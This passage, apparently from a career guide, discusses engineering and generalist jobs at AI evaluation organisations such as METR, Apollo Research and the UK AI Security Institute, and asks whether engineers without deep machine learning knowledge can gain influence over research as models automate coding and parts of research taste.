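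METR described baselining as short-term work and asked for at least 16 hours before the end of January. It also required real skill in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Baseliners experience clear and confusing tasks first-hand, and METR's task developers do some baselining themselves. The work could be useful experience for an engineer who has never built an evaluation, though it wouldn't by itself meet the requirement to have built one.

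### Openings for generalists

Generalist programmers can take several of these jobs, and employers sometimes ask for them by that name. In its May 2025 notice *Evals Software Engineer*, Apollo Research sought "strong generalist software engineers with a track record of taking ownership". In the 2026 post *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, the company says that none of the advertised roles requires a formal background in AI safety. Many of those roles are in security or on Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents for customers, so an engineer could join an evaluation organisation without working on evaluations.

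People who don't program have fewer openings, mostly in running the organisation. An older list of METR vacancies includes three operations jobs with "Generalist" in the title, at associate, lead and manager level. It also includes a Human Data Lead, who, according to *METR is hiring*, recruits and manages the skilled contractors who give feedback on agents' behaviour. That is probably the closest an operations job comes to the measurements. The only entry for non-programmers in METR's 2026 job feed was the general invitation to apply from 2023, in which METR welcomes operations specialists and communicators but warns that it may not look at an application for some time.

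Apollo Research's *Expression of Interest (Operations)* asks for people who have at least two years' experience in recruitment, human resources, operations or similar work, and who can work things out "without a playbook". Apollo's other non-programming jobs are for specialists. In December 2025, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* advertised for a legal and compliance manager and someone to handle relations with American intelligence agencies.

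The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts "talented generalists" among the members of its chemical and biological team, alongside virologists and engineers. For non-technical roles, it uses a CV and two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or take-home task. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. One exception among the technical roles is the senior chemical and biological engineering job, which is open only to UK nationals, who should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years.

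### Competition for places

These organisations have few openings. The *Coverage roster*, a 2026 count of vacancies, found 12 at Apollo, six at the UK institute and three at METR. These figures may overstate the openings, since one of the three entries in METR's own feed that year was the general invitation. Apollo had two full-time software engineers on its evaluations team in May 2025 and a software team of four in December, so it added only a couple of engineers in about seven months.

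The notices don't give numbers of applicants, so nobody can use them to calculate the odds of being hired. After several hiring rounds at Apollo, Hobbhahn wrote in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) that there were far more good applicants than positions. He had expected to find a job easily in 2022 because he was doing a doctorate in machine learning, but it was harder than he expected. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* guessed that applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single post.

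This seems to conflict with Barnes's complaint in 2025 that METR couldn't fill a senior software job. Both can be true if most applicants are junior people or aspiring researchers. In that case, the shortage of senior engineers does little to help beginners.

As of 30 September 2026, the American institute, now called CAISSI, listed software engineers among its staff and required US citizenship, but all six of its teams had stopped hiring.

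## How much say over research can an engineer gain without deeper machine learning knowledge?

An engineer can get an evaluation job, repair a lot of faulty tasks and still have little say in what the team studies. There is a fairly simple argument that engineers who know little about machine learning will hit a ceiling:

1. People shape evaluation research mainly by choosing what to measure and deciding what the results mean.
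2. Doing this well takes knowledge of how training affects models, and experience of research.
3. Organisations therefore leave these decisions to research staff.
4. Someone hired to build and run evaluations gets little practice in making such decisions, and may go on building and running evaluations indefinitely.

The division of labour in this argument exists, at least on paper. In 2024 METR wanted research scientists to work out which abilities it needed to evaluate, find the most promising directions and design the research roadmap. The research engineers it sought at about the same time would take part in the research by producing tasks, running experiments on elicitation, improving the tools and collaborating with "evaluation science researchers".

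METR later merged applications for its researcher jobs into one notice. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) groups the skills it wants from individual researchers under three headings:

- Research science includes knowing the literature, noticing subtle flaws in a method, getting useful results from a badly posed question and writing great papers.
- Research execution means getting unfamiliar projects done fast, and knowing how machine learning research tends to succeed or fail.
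- Software engineering covers building systems that other people can maintain and leading large projects from the first idea to delivery.

METR doesn't expect every applicant to have all of these skills, which fits Barnes's remark that only the sum of research and engineering ability matters. But its only example of an applicant with an acceptable gap is a narrowly focused researcher who does little software engineering, and it doesn't say the same about a narrowly focused engineer. A fourth heading, research management, applies only to the Research Stream Lead, who sets a team's agenda and must be able to hire researchers, develop them and judge their work.

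In March 2026, METR posted another version of the job ad, *Member of Technical Staff*, mainly to recruit for its Evaluation Execution team. METR described that team's work as much more about research execution and software engineering, "as opposed to research science". At the time, METR listed the stream that develops its capability measurements as paused. An engineer who joined then would probably have had little say at first in choosing research questions.

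Job notices can't show whether people stay in the roles they start in, and not all of the notices fit the argument. In 2024 METR wanted someone to lead the production of tasks that could determine whether a model is dangerous. It called the job "best-suited for a generalist who enjoys wearing many hats" and suggested that former founders, chief technology officers and engineering managers might fit. Whoever leads that work has a large influence on what METR measures. But METR also wanted this person to have a good sense of research direction, so engineering and management skills weren't enough.

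### Machine learning theory or research experience?

A person can have knowledge of training without research experience, or the reverse, but the ceiling argument doesn't separate the two. METR's research science skills are mostly about research in general and don't include the mathematics of training. A good statistician might already have several of them, as Nguyen and Fithian's work on time horizons suggests.

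Some questions require deep machine learning knowledge. An engineer who has never trained a model is not equipped to lead a study of which stage of training produced a behaviour. After learning to design experiments and write up the results, though, they could probably lead a study of how often scorers accept bad work.

MATS, the training programme that Hobbhahn recommended to beginners, has done two studies of employers' views on how people learn to do research. For the earlier one, its staff held anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses these interviews to describe three types of people. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. "Iterators" run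 experiments quickly and learn from each one. "Amplifiers" understand the research well enough to help with it, but are best at communication and at managing people and projects.

Most engineers who move into evaluations would start closest to the Iterators. According to yams and colleagues, almost all Iterators first proved themselves in another field, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. A new Iterator may work on something simply because other people say it's useful. After running many experiments and discussing them with other researchers, they become more selective and can develop research taste, or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

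This is a good reply to the ceiling argument because it means people can learn to choose experiments by running them, but it has limits. According to the study, some Iterators "may never lead teams of their own", and people hired from outside the field can need six months or more of further training. Its main example of an Iterator with research taste, Ethan Perez, is a machine learning researcher rather than a software engineer who changed careers.

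The 2024 interviews also suggest that research scientists could have as little say as engineers. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and didn't want another Connector. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. A research scientist who joined such an organisation would have spent most of their time on somebody else's agenda.

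MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It also found that leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting safety measures into their products. The product work requires senior software engineering skills, and the companies mostly fill those jobs with their own engineers. Outsiders who know a subject such as language model evaluations have some chance of getting a research job instead.

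Some of the employers said that three months, the usual length of a fellowship project, was often too short to tell whether someone could do research independently or only under close supervision. An engineer with an excellent record of carrying out other people's experiments may therefore still have to show that they can do research independently.

Both studies report what employers believe, and neither measures how many engineers came to lead research. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains researchers and the follow-up stresses the value of fellowships.

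### What happened to METR's research assistants

There is a little evidence that people moved from execution to research at METR, at least in its early days. In *METR is hiring*, written soon after the organisation changed its name from ARC Evals, METR stated that many of its research assistants "from earlier this year are now full-time researchers". The assistants designed and built tasks, tested different agent designs and reviewed how agents performed, which is close to what an engineer on an evaluation team does.

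The statement comes from an advertisement for the same job, and METR didn't say how many assistants it had employed, what the others went on to do, or what backgrounds any of them had. Some may have known a lot about machine learning when they arrived. METR valued the job partly as a way to "gauge fit" for longer-term work, so it may have been selecting people who were already good at research as much as training them.

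Stories of individual engineers who became research leads wouldn't show how likely that outcome is. People who succeed put their names on papers and give interviews, while those who stayed in infrastructure or left the field are much harder to find. A fair estimate would require tracking everyone who started in a given year.

### Influence without leading research

An engineer can affect other people's research without choosing their questions. The UK AI Security Institute's engineers work on Inspect, which METR and Apollo also use, and METR prefers applicants for its task development job to have used it. A change to Inspect can therefore affect measurements at several organisations, much as METR's switch to it changed some models' scores. Maintainers of such tools influence how people measure more than what they measure, but researchers are also more likely to try experiments that the software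 makes easy.

Evaluation results are also used outside the organisations that produce them. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by Philip Fox, describes METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science of AI's capabilities and risks. Anthropic included a summary of METR's tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Engineers who build or run such tasks help produce evidence that an AI company publishes alongside its model.

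The company has some control over that evidence. METR drafted the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some critics object that evaluations change too little in any case, because companies rarely have to act on a worrying result.

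Generalists who don't program have a different route. yams and colleagues found that organisations badly needed Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff, and often hired people with little experience of AI safety. About 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS still called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of building the field. These jobs can carry a lot of responsibility for people and projects. But several employers who wanted an Amplifier told MATS that they cared more about willingness to compromise than about research vision, which their existing leaders could supply. An operations manager may therefore become very important to a research team without much say in its agenda.

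### Automation of engineering and research taste

All of this assumes that people will keep doing the work, but an engineer who mainly offers fast, correct code now competes with the models they are testing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

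The ceiling argument makes research taste the scarce skill, which may be a reason for engineers to develop it instead, though models are getting better at parts of it too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight machine learning research tasks. It defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and its benchmark covers the last two.

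Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from coding skill by having the model or human expert under test only propose experiments. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. They then compared how much of that time people and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

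Twenty-four experts attempted the eight tasks, at least two for each, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. With so few tasks, the size of its lead is quite uncertain (the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 14.6 months.

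Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results. An evaluator deciding whether a propensity evaluation measures anything important often has neither. Models have done worse on other tests that are closer to that kind of judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic described TASTE, a benchmark that gives a model 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asks it to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimated that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work out better.

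METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article summarises another outlet's coverage, so the staff's verdict may have been milder. Still, people seem to have kept more of an advantage in designing evaluations, the kind of decision the ceiling argument is about, than in writing the code. They may not keep it for long, given how fast models have improved at choosing experiments.

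Experienced engineers are in a better position than beginners. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Few had wanted to hire a Connector in 2024, so demand can change quickly. MATS also hadn't formally checked how well its earlier findings held up.

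The best reply to the ceiling argument is that engineers might learn research taste by running a lot of experiments for other people. If the employers are right, automation will weaken that reply, because they will have less reason to pay beginners for work an AI agent can do. Beginners could use the same agents to run their own experiments, as the experts in TasteVal did without writing code. They would then practise choosing experiments much sooner, though probably with less help from experienced researchers, since MATS found that too few were available to supervise newcomers even in 2025.
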